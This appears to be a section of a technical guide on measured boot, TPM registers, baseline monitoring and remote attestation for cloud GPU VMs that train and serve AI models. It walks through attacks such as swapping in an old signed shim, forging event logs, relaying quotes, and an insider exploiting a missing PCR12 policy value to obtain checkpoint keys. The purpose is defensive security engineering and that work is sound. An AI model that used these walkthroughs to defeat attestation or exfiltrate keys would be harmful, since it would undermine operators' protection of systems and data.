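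An attacker can defeat the toy function. Suppose the altered bootloader has run and the register holds 74. The attacker sends one extra measurement, 34. The new value is the remainder of 7 × 74 + 34 = 552, which is 67, the same as after a normal boot.

SHA-256 rules out this trick. It has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros, and nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen output. Its outputs also don't show how similar two inputs are. Changing one bit of a bootloader gives a value that looks unrelated to the original, whereas replacing 30 with 31 moved the toy register only from 17 to 18.

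A TPM can keep several parallel sets of registers, called banks, each with its own hash function. The specification requires firmware to extend every active bank. If the firmware skipped one, an intruder could fill that bank with the values of a good boot. D'Onghia and Lioy recommend longer hashes, such as SHA-512, as protection against quantum computers, and point out that the TPM needs a bank for the longer hash too. An operator should therefore check which banks a provider's vTPM offers.

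### Replaying the event log

A register holds a single hash, and nobody can work out from it what the machine loaded, so the firmware also keeps an event log. Each entry contains a register number, an event type, a hash and some descriptive data. The log is too large for the TPM's memory, so the firmware keeps it in the machine's ordinary memory, and the operating system takes it over from there.

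A verifier, the service that checks a machine's boot evidence, uses the log as follows:

1. Obtain the register values in a form signed by the TPM, called a quote.
2. Set a simulated copy of each register to its starting value.
3. Go through the log in order and apply the extend rule to the register that each entry names.
4. Compare the simulated registers with the signed ones.
5. If they match, compare the hashes in the log with those of known good components.

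Suppose an intruder loads the altered bootloader from the toy example, then edits the log to list 30 instead of 31. Replaying the log gives 67, but the register holds 74, so the verifier knows the log is false. The verifier needs the register because any program with enough rights on the machine can write a log that looks valid.

A few details can make an accurate log fail the replay. Some entries, including the first in every log, are only informative and never went into a register, so the verifier has to skip them. PCR0 can start at 4 instead of 0 if the processor measured some code before the firmware started. The operating system may also fetch the log before the firmware has finished measuring. The firmware lists the late events in a second table, so the verifier needs that table as well as the log.

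A successful replay confirms the hashes in the log but not always the data beside them. For a Secure Boot setting, the hash covers the logged data, so the verifier can check the data by recalculating the hash. For a bootloader, the hash covers the program, while the data describes where the program came from and where it sat in memory. An intruder could change that description without affecting the replay, so a verifier should identify boot programs by their hashes and ignore the logged paths.

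If the firmware fails to boot from one device and tries the next, the log contains entries for both attempts. The Trusted Computing Group warns that malicious code from the first device could add entries that make it look as if it never ran. The verifier therefore has to account for every program in the log, including those from attempts that seem to have failed.

### What the main registers hold

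The PC specification assigns PCRs 0 to 7 to the firmware and leaves 8 to 15 to the operating system. For Linux, the UAPI Group's *UAPI.7 Linux TPM PCR Registry* lists which programs write to each register. Google and AWS use some of the registers differently.

| Register | PC specification and Linux | Google VMs | AWS VMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCR0 | Firmware code from the machine's maker | Firmware version and memory encryption technology | A constant |
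| PCR4 | Bootloader and boot attempts | On Linux, shim, the second bootloader and the kernel | Every program that the UEFI firmware runs |
| PCR5 | Bootloader settings and the disk's partition table | Partition table | Same as the specification |
| PCR7 | Secure Boot settings and the certificates used | Secure Boot policy | Secure Boot policy |
| PCR12 | On Linux, the kernel command line and other added settings | On Windows, data events; normally missing from Linux boot reports | Command line passed to the boot program |

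On a physical server, PCR0 changes when the firmware does. Google Cloud records only the firmware version, the encryption technology and a separator in PCR0. The separator is a fixed entry that marks the end of the firmware's measurements. PCR0's value therefore stays the same for the life of a VM. A major firmware update or a change of encryption technology changes the value only for new VMs.

AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* explains that PCR0 and PCR1 always contain constants so that AWS can update its early boot code safely. If these registers held real firmware hashes, each update could lock customers out of secrets they had sealed to them. A correct PCR0 value on AWS is therefore no evidence about the firmware, and an auditor should not count it as a passed check.

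PCR4 is the most informative register for a customer because it contains hashes of the boot programs. PCR5 changes whenever someone adds, removes or modifies a partition, so it often differs for harmless reasons. Google ignores PCR5, along with PCR0 and PCR12, when it compares a boot with its baseline, the register values expected of a good boot.

The firmware first records in PCR7 whether Secure Boot is on and the contents of the PK, KEK, db and dbx. It then adds the db entry it used to approve each boot program. If someone enables its debugging mode, the firmware records that too. Turning Secure Boot off therefore changes PCR7, even if the VM loads the same files.

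What PCR12 records depends on the bootloader. TianoCore's *Other Trusted Boot chains* explains that the GRUB bootloader records the kernel command line (the options the kernel receives when it starts, such as which disk to use) in PCR8 and every file it reads in PCR9. A check on PCR12 could therefore pass on a VM that uses GRUB even if someone had changed the command line.

### An old signed shim in the record

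Suppose a training VM trusts Microsoft's 2011 certificate for third-party boot programs and has a dbx from before June 9, 2026. An intruder with administrator rights replaces its shim with one of the eleven old versions that ESET found. At the next start, the following happens:

1. The VM firmware records the Secure Boot settings in PCR7. The intruder hasn't changed them, so PCR7 has its usual value.
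2. The firmware checks the old shim. The signature is valid, db contains the signer's certificate, and dbx doesn't contain the file's hash, so the shim passes.
3. The firmware records in PCR7 that it relied on Microsoft's 2011 certificate. If the VM's normal shim passes under the same certificate, PCR7 still has its usual value.
4. The firmware adds the old shim's hash to PCR4, which now differs from its value in a normal boot.
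5. The old shim starts.

Nothing that runs after step 4 can restore PCR4. An administrator can also identify the file that caused the difference by comparing the log with ESET's list of hashes for all eleven shims. Both ESET and the firmware use Authenticode hashes, which leave out the signature and a few header fields, so an ordinary hashing tool will give a different value for the same file.

PCR7 did not reflect the swap because it records the rules for accepting a program, not the program itself. Under the specification, the firmware measures each db entry only once per boot, so it can start a second program that relies on the same certificate without adding anything to PCR7.

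AWS describes the same weakness in its own service. A customer can have a key released to any VM with the right PCR7 value, so the policy doesn't have to change after every software update. But VMs running old images signed with the same certificate also get the key. To exclude them, the customer has to create a new certificate, put it in the policy and update the images.

Shim's own entries may reveal some swaps. According to TianoCore, shim records in PCR7 whether it used its built-in certificate, db or the MOK list to approve the next program. The UAPI Group says shim also measures its SBAT data and most of its certificates there. An old shim from another vendor may therefore change PCR7 as well. But shim makes these entries, not the firmware, and an attacker who has exploited an old boot program may be able to add any that are missing. The PCR4 entry is much stronger evidence because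 the firmware makes it before the old shim runs.

### From the boot program to the files on disk

The GPU driver, Python libraries and training code are files on the VM's root filesystem, the part of the disk that holds the operating system and its programs. An ordinary measured boot ends before the VM reads most of them. Operators can extend the record to these files with a unified kernel image and a filesystem hash.

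On a conventional Linux system, the bootloader reads several separate files, including the kernel and the initrd, a small temporary filesystem with the tools needed to find and unlock the real disk. The GRUB bootloader measures every command it executes and every file it reads, so even a harmless change to the boot menu can alter the registers.

A unified kernel image (UKI) combines the kernel, the initrd and the command line in one file with systemd-stub, a small program from the systemd project that starts the kernel. UEFI firmware treats the UKI as a single boot program, so one signature and one hash in PCR4 cover everything in it. systemd-stub measures the parts of the UKI again into PCR11, in a fixed order. These values depend only on the contents of the image, so an operator can calculate them in advance.

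The built-in command line counts as one of these parts. If someone supplies a different one at startup, systemd records it in PCR12. This matters because the command line can also contain a hash that covers the whole root filesystem. Linux has a feature called dm-verity for this purpose. The operator prepares the hash when building the image:

1. Divide the filesystem into blocks of 4 KB and hash each one.
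2. Pack the hashes into new blocks. With 32-byte hashes, 128 fit into one block.
3. Hash the new blocks and repeat until only one block remains. The hash of this last block is the root hash.
4. Put the root hash on the command line inside the UKI.

A 10 GB filesystem has about 2.6 million blocks. The levels of hashes above them contain 20,480, 160, 2 and 1 blocks, which together add less than 1 percent to the space used. When a program reads a block, the kernel hashes that block and checks the result against the levels above it, up to the root hash, so it doesn't have to hash the whole disk at startup.

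If an intruder changes one line in a training library, the block's hash no longer matches and the kernel won't read the block. The intruder could recalculate all the hashes, but that would produce a new root hash, which has to go on the command line. Putting it into the UKI changes PCR4 and PCR11 and invalidates its signature, while supplying it at startup changes PCR12. The same checks protect the GPU driver if it is on this filesystem.

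AWS supports this approach with Attestable AMIs, machine images built so that another party can check them. Their boot program contains hashes, and the VM can't load binaries that don't match them. AWS's *Compute PCR measurements for a custom AMI* describes a tool that calculates PCR4, PCR7 and PCR12 from the UKI, using SHA-384, while the operator builds the image, so the operator knows the right values before any VM starts. Customers who don't use Secure Boot need to check both PCR4 and PCR12, because PCR4 alone wouldn't reveal a changed command line.

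AWS says that a single hash can then describe exactly what code a VM will execute. On an AI machine, this is true only if the image leaves no other way to run code. The filesystem hash doesn't cover packages that a training job may download at startup, or checkpoints it may open in older Python formats that can contain instructions as well as numbers.

The protected filesystem also has to be read-only, so installing a new GPU driver means building a new image. This changes little for operators who already put signed drivers into their images. Checkpoints, logs and incoming training data change constantly, so they have to go on other disks that the root hash doesn't cover.

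The finished weights on a serving machine don't change, so an operator could put them in a separate read-only image with its own root hash. Just before making such an image available, systemd can measure its root hash and details of any signature on it. systemd stores the result in an extra register that it creates in the TPM, because the 24 standard registers leave little room. Anyone with access to the TPM can delete and recreate this register. To expose tampering, systemd records the register's identity in PCR9 and allows the first write only during the initrd stage. By default, systemd makes these measurements only on systems that start through systemd-stub.

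### What IMA adds while the machine runs

Many training machines need a writable filesystem because researchers install packages and edit code on them. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can add files on that filesystem to the record. When a program is about to use a file, the kernel hashes the file, adds an entry to a separate log, and extends PCR10. The record can then include an altered startup script or training library, which ordinary boot measurements miss.

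D'Onghia and Lioy note that IMA needs a policy that specifies which files the kernel measures. The kernel treats a Python script as data read by the Python interpreter, so a policy that covers only executable programs would record the interpreter but miss the training script. Covering every file would include the script, but the kernel would also hash each checkpoint and data file, which could slow down a job that reads terabytes.

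PCR10 has no single correct value, because programs that run at the same time may open the same files in a different order after each restart, and the order changes the register, as in the toy example. The UAPI Group distinguishes between using a register to seal a secret and using it to review what a machine has done. PCR10 is a poor choice for sealing, which requires a value the operator can predict, but it suits review, which requires only a complete log that matches the register. The verifier replays IMA's log and then looks up each file's hash.

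The kernel makes these measurements, so they are only as reliable as the kernel. An intruder who takes control of the running kernel can stop IMA from recording anything further, although the earlier entries remain. IMA measures files, so it doesn't record code that a program receives over the network and runs directly from memory.

### TPMSpy: comparing the log with what the TPM received

A replay shows whether the log matches the registers, but not whether the software measured everything it is documented to measure. In *TPMSpy*, Lacko and Švenda (2026) built a tool to check this from outside the machine and published its code.

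Lacko and Švenda ran each test system as a VM under QEMU, an open-source program for running VMs, with a software TPM in a separate process. TPMSpy sits between QEMU and the TPM and records every command, like the hardware interposers that attackers use on physical servers. The guest needs no changes, and malware inside it cannot edit the recording. The researchers then collected the guest's event log and compared it with the recording. They assumed that the host, the hypervisor and the software TPM were trustworthy.

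Most of the tests used NixOS, a Linux distribution that makes it easy to rebuild old software versions exactly. These tests covered systemd versions 245 to 258, released between 2020 and 2025, with 1,000 boots per version to find any changes in values or order. Lacko and Švenda also recorded Ubuntu 24, Fedora 41 to 43 and Windows 11 with BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption. Recording took about 40 milliseconds of processor time per boot on Fedora 43, so developers could run this check after every software change.

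The firmware's event logs agreed with the recordings. The problems were measurements that reached the TPM but were missing from that log, and differences between the software and its documentation:

| Finding | System | Effect on a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| IMA's entries appear only in its own log | Fedora and Ubuntu | The firmware's log cannot explain PCR10 |
| Entries that systemd makes after the kernel starts appear only in a separate file | Fedora 43 with a UKI | The firmware's log cannot fully explain PCR11 and PCR15 |
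| The bootloader measured the command line into PCR8 for years before the documentation mentioned it | NixOS with systemd 245 | PCR8 contains an unexplained measurement |
| A documented measurement of the filesystem's identity never arrived in PCR15 | Fedora 43 with a UKI | A policy based on the documentation expects an entry that isn't there |

Lacko and Švenda say that the inconsistencies prevent reliable remote attestation on the affected systems. For the misplaced entries, their results support the narrower claim that a verifier can't reproduce some register values from the firmware's log alone, but can if it also replays the logs of systemd and IMA. Collecting systemd's entries has been easier since version 255, which keeps them in a dedicated file. Earlier versions recorded them only in the general system journal.

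On Fedora 43, the researchers expected the bootloader to measure the command line into PCR12 but found no such entry. Its absence may be harmless. According to systemd's documentation, a command line built into a UKI goes into PCR11 with the rest of the image, so the bootloader doesn't need to measure it again. A verifier that requires an entry in PCR12 would reject a good boot.

TPMSpy cannot detect a program that nobody measured, because the TPM receives no measurement of it. The log and the registers would still match. Finding these omissions requires examining the boot software itself, which is difficult for closed firmware.

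The experiments also didn't include the large clouds' vTPMs or any physical GPU server. A cloud customer cannot place TPMSpy between a rented VM and its vTPM, because that connection is on the provider's host. The customer can still boot the same image under QEMU on its own machine and see which registers the bootloader, kernel and systemd extend. The firmware's registers will differ in the cloud, but the test shows which logs the verifier has to collect.

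## Comparing each boot with a baseline and handling mismatches

The simplest way to use a measured boot record is to compare it with the record of an earlier, good boot. The provider keeps the earlier boot's register values as a baseline and reports a mismatch when a later boot produces different ones. Google Cloud calls this integrity monitoring and turns it on by default for its Shielded VMs, but among bare-metal servers only the A4X and C4A series support it.

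### What Google compares at each restart

Each boot produces one report for its early part and one for its late part. On Linux, both reports compare only PCR4 (boot programs) and PCR7 (Secure Boot settings) with the baseline. PCR4 covers only shim in the early report, and the late report adds the second bootloader and the kernel. A new kernel therefore fails only the late check. A replaced shim should fail both, because the late PCR4 value builds on the early one.

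| Boot | Early report | Late report | Next entries in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Pass | Pass | A shutdown event when the VM stops |
| Expected kernel update | Pass | Fail | A baseline reset, then two new reports that pass |
| Unexplained kernel change | Pass | Fail | No reset until someone acts |

Until someone resets the baseline, an expected change and an attack look the same in the log. The underlying problem, identified in *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021), is that a verifier that compares only hashes can't distinguish a legitimate update from malicious tampering. It needs other evidence, such as a change record or a signature on the updated files.

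According to systemd's documentation, the Linux kernel records its command line and the temporary initrd filesystem in PCR9, but Google's Linux reports don't compare PCR9 with the baseline. An intruder who changes only the initrd could probably pass both checks, unless the image combines the command line and initrd with the kernel in one measured file.

### When the first boot was already bad

Google Cloud derives the first baseline from what it calls the "implicitly trusted boot image". If that image contains an altered kernel, the baseline will include it and later boots with that kernel will pass, while replacing it with a clean kernel would trigger an alert.

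This weakness matters most for clusters that replace VMs instead of restarting them. Each new VM gets its baseline from its own image, so an altered image can spread across the cluster without causing a mismatch. To detect this, the operator has to compare each new VM's measurements with reference values from outside the VM.

If AWS customers calculate the baseline values while building an image, a VM that boots something else fails the comparison on its first boot. AWS's *Attestable AMIs* explains that this approach requires each VM to return to its original state at every restart. AWS suggests using a read-only root filesystem and keeping any changes in memory, so that they disappear when the VM restarts.

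Calculated values still depend on a clean build and on checking the right registers. GitHub's *GHSA-xrv8-2pf5-f3q7* (2025) reports that versions of AWS's calculation tool before 1.1.0 mistakenly gave no expected value for PCR12, which records changes to the kernel command line. If Secure Boot was off, someone with permission to edit a VM's stored UEFI data could add a command line that disabled the filesystem's integrity check. This left PCR4 unchanged, so a policy that checked neither PCR7 nor PCR12 would accept the VM. The corrected tool includes PCR12 with an expected value of zero.

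For physical systems, the manufacturer can supply the baseline values. According to NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements*, the company publishes them for each software and firmware release, but only for registers that don't vary between machines or configurations. The operator needs another baseline for the rest.

On Google Cloud, an operator can build a separate list of known good values. Google Cloud's *Automating responses to integrity validation failures* includes sample code that looks up the values from a failed boot in such a list. If the values are there, the code resets the VM's baseline, and otherwise it stops the VM. The code doesn't look up boots that pass, so it would never check a new VM made from a bad image. To check those VMs too, an operator has to change the code to look up every boot.

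### Updating a cluster without losing the baseline

A kernel update changes PCR4 on every node at its next restart. If staff respond by resetting all the baselines, they also accept anything an intruder changed in the meantime. On a cluster of 10,000 nodes, one altered kernel would be hidden among 9,999 expected failures. If staff know the new value in advance, only the altered node will fail to match it.

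The following procedure is based on Google's advice to update one VM first, with added steps for checking the new values and withdrawing the old ones:

1. List what the update will change. A new kernel or bootloader changes PCR4, while new certificates or revocations change PCR7. Making these changes in separate restarts makes each mismatch easier to explain.
2. Predict the new values if possible. AWS's tool does this for images that combine the kernel and its settings in one file. On other Linux systems, systemd-pcrlock can predict some registers from the boot files, though systemd still labels the tool experimental.
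3. Update one isolated test node and restart it twice to see whether its values stay the same. Check that the GPU driver loads and a short training job runs.
4. Compare the node's values with the prediction. If there is no prediction, capture the values from this node and have a second person check where the update came from.
5. Add the new values to the accepted list and set a date for removing the old ones.
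6. Update the remaining nodes in batches, after saving checkpoints. Reset a node's baseline and return it to work only if it matches the new values.
7. On the removal date, update or replace any node that still reports the old values, then delete them from the list.

During steps 5 to 7, the cluster accepts both versions. systemd-pcrlock supports this, and systemd's documentation gives an example with both kernel 6.5.5 and kernel 6.5.7. The tool makes no prediction for a register if the event log contains measurements it doesn't recognize, so an operator may have to describe more of the boot before using it.

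Deleting the old values prevents an intruder from going back to a vulnerable kernel. If they stayed in the list, reinstalling the old kernel would cause a mismatch, and Google's sample code would then find the old values and make them the baseline again. Providers revoke old host credentials after a patch for the same reason.

A GPU driver update needs a different check. Google Cloud advises resetting the baseline after installing a kernel driver, but on an ordinary Linux image the kernel loads the GPU driver from disk after the measurements in PCR4. So a driver-only update may cause no mismatch, and a pass doesn't confirm that the right driver loaded. But if the driver is on a filesystem whose hash is part of the measured boot file, the update changes PCR4.

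### Ten false alarms at every restart

Suppose 0.1 percent of a cluster's 10,000 nodes mismatch for harmless reasons at each restart, producing 10 alerts. With weekly restarts, that makes 520 alerts a year, which take 260 hours to investigate at half an hour each. If a real attack causes one more alert that year, someone who dismisses every alert as harmless will be right 99.8 percent of the time. Staff in this position can easily get used to resetting the baseline without investigating.

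The 0.1 percent is an assumption, and the real rate will vary between clusters. Google Cloud warns that kernel updates cause validation failures, so an unattended update can trigger an unexpected alert. Operators can avoid these alerts on a training cluster by turning off unattended kernel updates and installing updates only through the planned procedure.

Secure Boot certificate updates can cause alerts long after they are applied. Google Cloud notes that on Linux, the new certificates take effect in the VM's firmware variables without a restart. PCR7 changes only at the next boot, which on a training node may be weeks later, when the staff on duty may not know about the update. Restarting each node right after the update avoids the delay.

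Software updates can also move a measurement to another register. Lacko and Švenda observed that systemd's bootloader began recording the kernel command line in PCR12 instead of PCR8 in version 251. A policy that checked either register would have failed after that update even if the command line was the same. According to the systemd project, some firmware on physical servers records CPU voltages or temperatures in PCR1 or PCR3, so these registers can differ at every boot. An operator should leave such registers out of the comparison unless an important check depends on them.

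Grouping alerts by register and new value reduces the work further. Ten nodes with the same new PCR4 value probably have one cause, so staff can investigate them together. They should treat the shared value as harmless only if it matches a planned update, because an attacker who altered the shared image would also produce the same value on every node.

Resetting baselines automatically after every failure would remove both the alerts and the protection. Google's sample code resets only to values on the approved list, and only after the late report arrives. It waits because a reset replaces both the early and late baselines. If the code reset after a good early report, it could accept an altered kernel that it hadn't checked yet.

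The list and the code then need as much protection as the baselines. Google's standard instance administrator role includes permission to reset a baseline, so people who only start and stop training nodes may be able to make an altered boot look normal. A custom role without that permission is safer. The operator can also set an alert for any baseline reset that isn't part of a planned update.

### An alert doesn't stop the VM

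When a Google VM fails the comparison, the result appears in the logs and monitoring metrics, but the VM keeps running. Nobody receives a notification unless the operator has set one up. On Azure, Microsoft says, Defender for Cloud raises an alert that lists the failed components. Defender needs an extension in the guest to monitor boot integrity. Microsoft rates a failed attestation as medium severity but a missing extension as only low, so an auditor should check that every GPU node has the extension.

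Google's sample code can stop the VM, but only after the altered software has started, because the failure has to reach the log and then the code before the code can request a shutdown. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) measured how quickly a similar system could react. When a server ran an unapproved script, Keylime, an open-source tool for checking Linux machines, detected it in under a second and revoked the server's network keys. Other servers had cut it off after about three seconds. This is fast enough to limit many attacks, but a password or access token can leave the machine in less time, so withholding keys until the boot passes gives stronger protection.

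Automatic shutdown can also delay a large training job. At the assumed false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, and with independent failures, a job on 1,000 nodes has a 63 percent chance of at least one harmless mismatch at each restart (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If the job needs every node, these shutdowns will usually prevent it from restarting right away. Spare nodes reduce the delay.

For most clusters, a better automatic response is to stop scheduling work on the node and block its network access, except for a connection for investigators. This isolates the node while keeping its event log in memory. For a node that holds especially sensitive weights, immediate shutdown may still be worth the lost evidence.

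### Investigating an unexplained mismatch

Google Cloud advises stopping a VM after an unexpected failure and investigating the cause. A shutdown erases the event log and other evidence in memory, so the operator should save these first if the node is already isolated. The full response has seven steps:

1. Stop scheduling work on the node and isolate it. Don't restart it or reset its baseline.
2. Save the provider's boot reports, the firmware's event log and any separate logs from systemd and IMA.
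3. Stop the VM and copy its disk. On Google Cloud, also make a machine image, because a disk snapshot doesn't contain the Secure Boot variables.
4. Find the register that changed, then the first log entry that differs from a good boot.
5. Compare the change with update records, VM settings and other nodes.
6. Build a new VM from an image whose values match the approved list.
7. Replace every credential that the old VM could use, and check the training data and checkpoints it could change.

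In step 4, a hurried reader can misread Google's log because it numbers the measured and expected values separately, and neither numbering matches the register numbers. In an early report, for example, PCR7 is item 3 in the measured values but item 2 in the expected ones. A reader who compares items with the same number could see a change where there was none.

| What changed | Possible harmless cause | Possible attack | Where to look |
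|---|---|---|---|
| PCR4 in both reports | New shim | Old or altered shim | The shim's hash and the list of revoked shims |
| PCR4 in the late report only | New bootloader or kernel | Altered bootloader or kernel | The package record and the file on the copied disk |
| PCR7 | New certificates or revocations | Secure Boot off, or an extra trusted key | The VM's settings log and certificate lists |

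The systemd-pcrlock tool can display the event log as a table and check it against the registers. On a suspect node, a compromised kernel could alter the tool's output, so the investigator should confirm it by replaying the saved log on a clean machine and comparing the result with the register values in the provider's report. If the operator had to stop the VM before saving the log, hashing the boot files on the copied disk may still identify the change.

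Step 6 requires a new VM because repairing the old one could leave malicious files that the boot measurements don't cover. Restoring a machine image of the suspect VM could also bring back an unwanted signing key in its firmware variables.

The credentials in step 7 include storage tokens, SSH keys, cluster passwords and secrets sealed in the old VM's vTPM. The period to investigate starts before the failed boot, because an intruder who changed the bootloader from inside the VM already had administrator rights before the restart. On a long training run, the intruder may have had those rights for weeks. Checkpoints from that whole period are suspect, even though the previous boot matched the baseline.

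Saved attestation records can help investigators find other affected nodes. Red Hat's *Keylime's durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) describes a system that keeps attestation evidence so that auditors can replay past checks, including "what if" checks with different rules. Once investigators know the hash of a malicious bootloader, they can search the records of earlier boots across the cluster for it, and may find nodes that passed because the bootloader was already in their baseline.

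## Remote attestation: releasing keys only to a verified virtual machine

A baseline comparison raises an alert only after the altered VM has started. With remote attestation, the VM starts without a secret it needs, sends another machine evidence of how it booted, and gets the secret only if the evidence passes. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), a verifier must be able to grant or withhold something, because one that only writes to a log nobody checks does not improve security.

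Suppose a company trains a model on GPU VMs at AWS and saves an encrypted checkpoint every hour. It wants only VMs started from its approved training image to get the decryption key. The key should not go to an administrator who starts a VM from a different image, or to an intruder who replaces the kernel.

### From random number to key

With a standard TPM, the exchange has eight steps:

1. The VM asks for the key. The verifier replies with a fresh random number, called a nonce.
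2. The VM passes the nonce to its TPM and names the registers to report.
3. The TPM signs a quote, which contains the nonce, the list of registers and a hash of their values.
4. The VM returns the quote together with the register values and the event log.
5. The verifier checks the signature and follows the signing key's certificates up to an authority it trusts.
6. It checks that the quote contains the nonce it just sent.
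7. It replays the log and compares the result with the signed registers.
8. It compares the measurements with its policy and releases the key if they match.

Without step 5, any program could generate a signing key and imitate a TPM. Without step 6, an intruder could record a quote from a clean boot and send it again after replacing the kernel.

The verifier's own code can also fail. Rapid7 (2024) describes a flaw in tpm2_checkquote, a common tool for checking quotes. An attacker could alter the list of registers in an input file to make the tool assign values to the wrong registers. Version 5.7 fixed the flaw. Anyone who builds a verifier should test it with both valid and invalid evidence.

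### Endorsement keys and attestation keys

A TPM's identity comes from its endorsement key (EK), a key pair that the manufacturer creates and usually certifies. For a vTPM, the cloud provider takes the manufacturer's role. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) explains that the TPM signs quotes with a separate attestation key (AK), which protects privacy and limits the use of the EK.

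Someone has to confirm that both keys belong to the same TPM. The EK can normally decrypt but not sign, so a certificate authority uses a challenge:

1. The TPM creates an AK and sends its public half along with the EK's certificate.
2. The authority encrypts a random secret so that only the TPM with that EK can open it, and only if that TPM also holds the AK.
3. The TPM returns the secret, and the authority issues a certificate for the AK.

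On Google Cloud, a verifier with the right permission can look up both public keys of a Shielded VM. Google Cloud suggests using them to confirm a VM's identity before sending it sensitive information. According to Google Cloud's *Method: instances.getShieldedVmIdentity*, the certificate fields can be empty, in which case the verifier has to rely on Google's reply to link the keys to the VM.

The company could encrypt its checkpoint key with a VM's public EK so that only that VM's vTPM could decrypt it. This would restrict the key to that VM but wouldn't verify how the VM booted, because a VM with a replaced kernel still has the same vTPM.

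### Tying the evidence to the connection

A valid quote doesn't show which VM is at the other end of the network connection. In a relay attack, a VM with a replaced kernel forwards the verifier's nonce to a clean VM and returns the clean VM's quote as its own. That quote would pass all the checks in the list above.

To prevent this relay attack, the VM creates a key pair and includes the public key in the signed evidence. With an ordinary TPM quote, the VM can hash the public key with the nonce and have the TPM sign the hash instead of the nonce alone. The verifier then encrypts the secret with that public key. The relaying VM receives the encrypted secret, but only the clean VM can decrypt it. If the key also secures the network connection, the evidence covers everything sent over that connection.

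This protection fails if an approved VM attests to a public key that came from outside it. On AWS, whoever runs the attestation tool chooses the public key, so an intruder with a command line on an approved VM could submit their own key and decrypt the reply on another machine. The approved image should therefore have no command-line access. AWS's *Build the sample Amazon Linux 2023 image description* provides an example without SSH, EC2 Instance Connect or a serial console.

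A training cluster replaces its nodes, so the company accepts any VM whose evidence shows the approved image and the right account role. The policy for a single long-lived VM can be stricter. Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing* includes a policy that accepts only a VM with a specified ID.

An attestation key reliably identifies a VM only if no other VM uses the same key. Rezabek and colleagues warn that several confidential VMs on one host may share a vTPM certificate chain, which makes cloned identities harder to detect. They propose a public registry of attestation keys that a verifier could check for duplicates.

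### Setting up the checkpoint key on AWS

AWS made EC2 instance attestation generally available in September 2025, including for instances with GPUs and AI chips, as AWS (2025) announced. It relies on NitroTPM, AWS's vTPM, and on the Key Management Service (KMS), which stores encryption keys and can also act as the verifier. AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* outlines the process, which for the training company would go as follows:

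1. Write an image description that lists the operating system, GPU driver and training code. Build the image on an Amazon Linux 2023 machine with at least 12 GB of storage, using KIWI NG, an open-source image builder.
2. Read the expected values of PCR4, PCR7 and PCR12 from the file that the build produces.
3. Upload the disk image and register it with UEFI boot and TPM support turned on.
4. Add the expected values to the key policy in KMS.
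5. Start a GPU VM from the image and give it the training role. At startup, the VM creates an RSA key pair and requests an attestation document that contains the public key.
6. The VM sends the document to KMS with its request. If the role and register values match the policy, KMS encrypts its reply with the public key from the document.

The attestation document replaces an ordinary quote. The Nitro hypervisor signs it, whereas a key inside the vTPM would sign an ordinary quote. The document contains a timestamp, the register values and the certificates needed to check the signature.

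AWS's example policy has one condition for the role, one for PCR4 and one that requires PCR12 to be zero. It allows two operations that the training VMs need. To save a checkpoint, a VM requests a data key from KMS. KMS returns two copies of the key, one that the VM can decrypt and one encrypted under the master key, which stays in KMS. The VM encrypts the checkpoint with the first copy, stores the second beside the checkpoint and erases the first. To resume training, a VM sends KMS the stored copy for decryption, along with a new attestation document.

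KMS doesn't use a nonce. According to AWS's *Get the NitroTPM Attestation Document*, the nonce field is for outside verifiers. Someone who records an attestation document and sends it to KMS again gets a reply that only the original VM's private key can decrypt. The VM should therefore create a new key pair for each request and delete the private key afterwards.

A company that keeps its keys outside AWS has to check the attestation document itself. AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* says to check that every certificate is within its validity period but to turn off checks against revocation lists. The root certificate is valid for 30 years. If AWS ever lost control of a signing key, the company would need to learn of it by some means other than a revocation list.

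AWS engineers demonstrated the method with a language model in a conference session that Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. They encrypted a Mistral 7B model of about 4 GB and tied its key to register values. A VM with an NVIDIA A10G GPU then decrypted and served the model. The software also added the model's hash to PCR15 so a user could check which model was answering. This entry is only as reliable as the software that makes it, so the user has to check PCR4 as well.

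In the demonstration's scenario, a model owner lets a customer run the model in the customer's own account. The customer has to know what the approved image contains, and a hash alone doesn't show this. The engineers packaged the application with Nix, which supports reproducible builds, so both parties can build the image from the same description and check that they get the same register values.

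### Testing with changed images

A successful request shows that the approved VM can get the key but not that other VMs can't. The company should also run tests that ought to fail:

| Test | Expected result | Likely fault if the result differs |
|---|---|---|
| Approved image and training role | KMS releases the key | Wrong role or register value |
| Ordinary VM with the same role and no attestation document | KMS refuses | Another part of the policy allows access |
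| Image rebuilt with one changed line of training code | KMS refuses because PCR4 differs | The code is outside the measured filesystem |
| Approved disk with one file changed after the build | The kernel won't read the changed part | The filesystem check is off |
| Approved image with an added kernel option | KMS refuses because PCR12 differs, or Secure Boot blocks the option | The policy leaves out PCR12, and Secure Boot is off |
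| Administrator asks KMS to decrypt directly | KMS refuses | The default key policy is still in place |

In the fourth test, KMS may still release the key. The boot file is unchanged, so PCR4 matches, but the filesystem hash inside that file stops the altered code from running.

### Advisory GHSA-xrv8-2pf5-f3q7: the missing PCR12 value

Early versions of AWS's measurement tool led customers to write policies that would have failed the fifth test. The GitHub advisory is dated December 5, 2025. Snyk's *Arbitrary Command Injection Affecting nitro-tpm-pcr-compute package* (2025) credits the finding to Alexander Graf, one of the AWS engineers who gave the re:Invent talk.

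The tool gave no expected value for PCR12, so a customer who relied on its output could easily write a policy that checked only PCR4. With Secure Boot off, the boot code in these images appends any command-line text it receives to the built-in command line and records the addition only in PCR12.

An insider at the training company could have used this gap to get the checkpoint key:

1. The insider copies the approved image and changes a startup script so that it uploads decrypted checkpoints to an outside server.
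2. In the copy's stored UEFI data, they add a boot entry with a kernel option that turns off the filesystem check.
3. They start a VM from the copy and give it the training role.
4. The firmware measures the original boot file, so PCR4 has the approved value. PCR12 changes, but the policy doesn't check it.
5. The kernel runs the altered script. When the VM asks for the key, KMS releases it.

The advisory rates the flaw as medium (6.0 out of 10), partly because the attacker must already have high privileges. That understates the problem for this company, which set up attestation to keep out insiders with those privileges.

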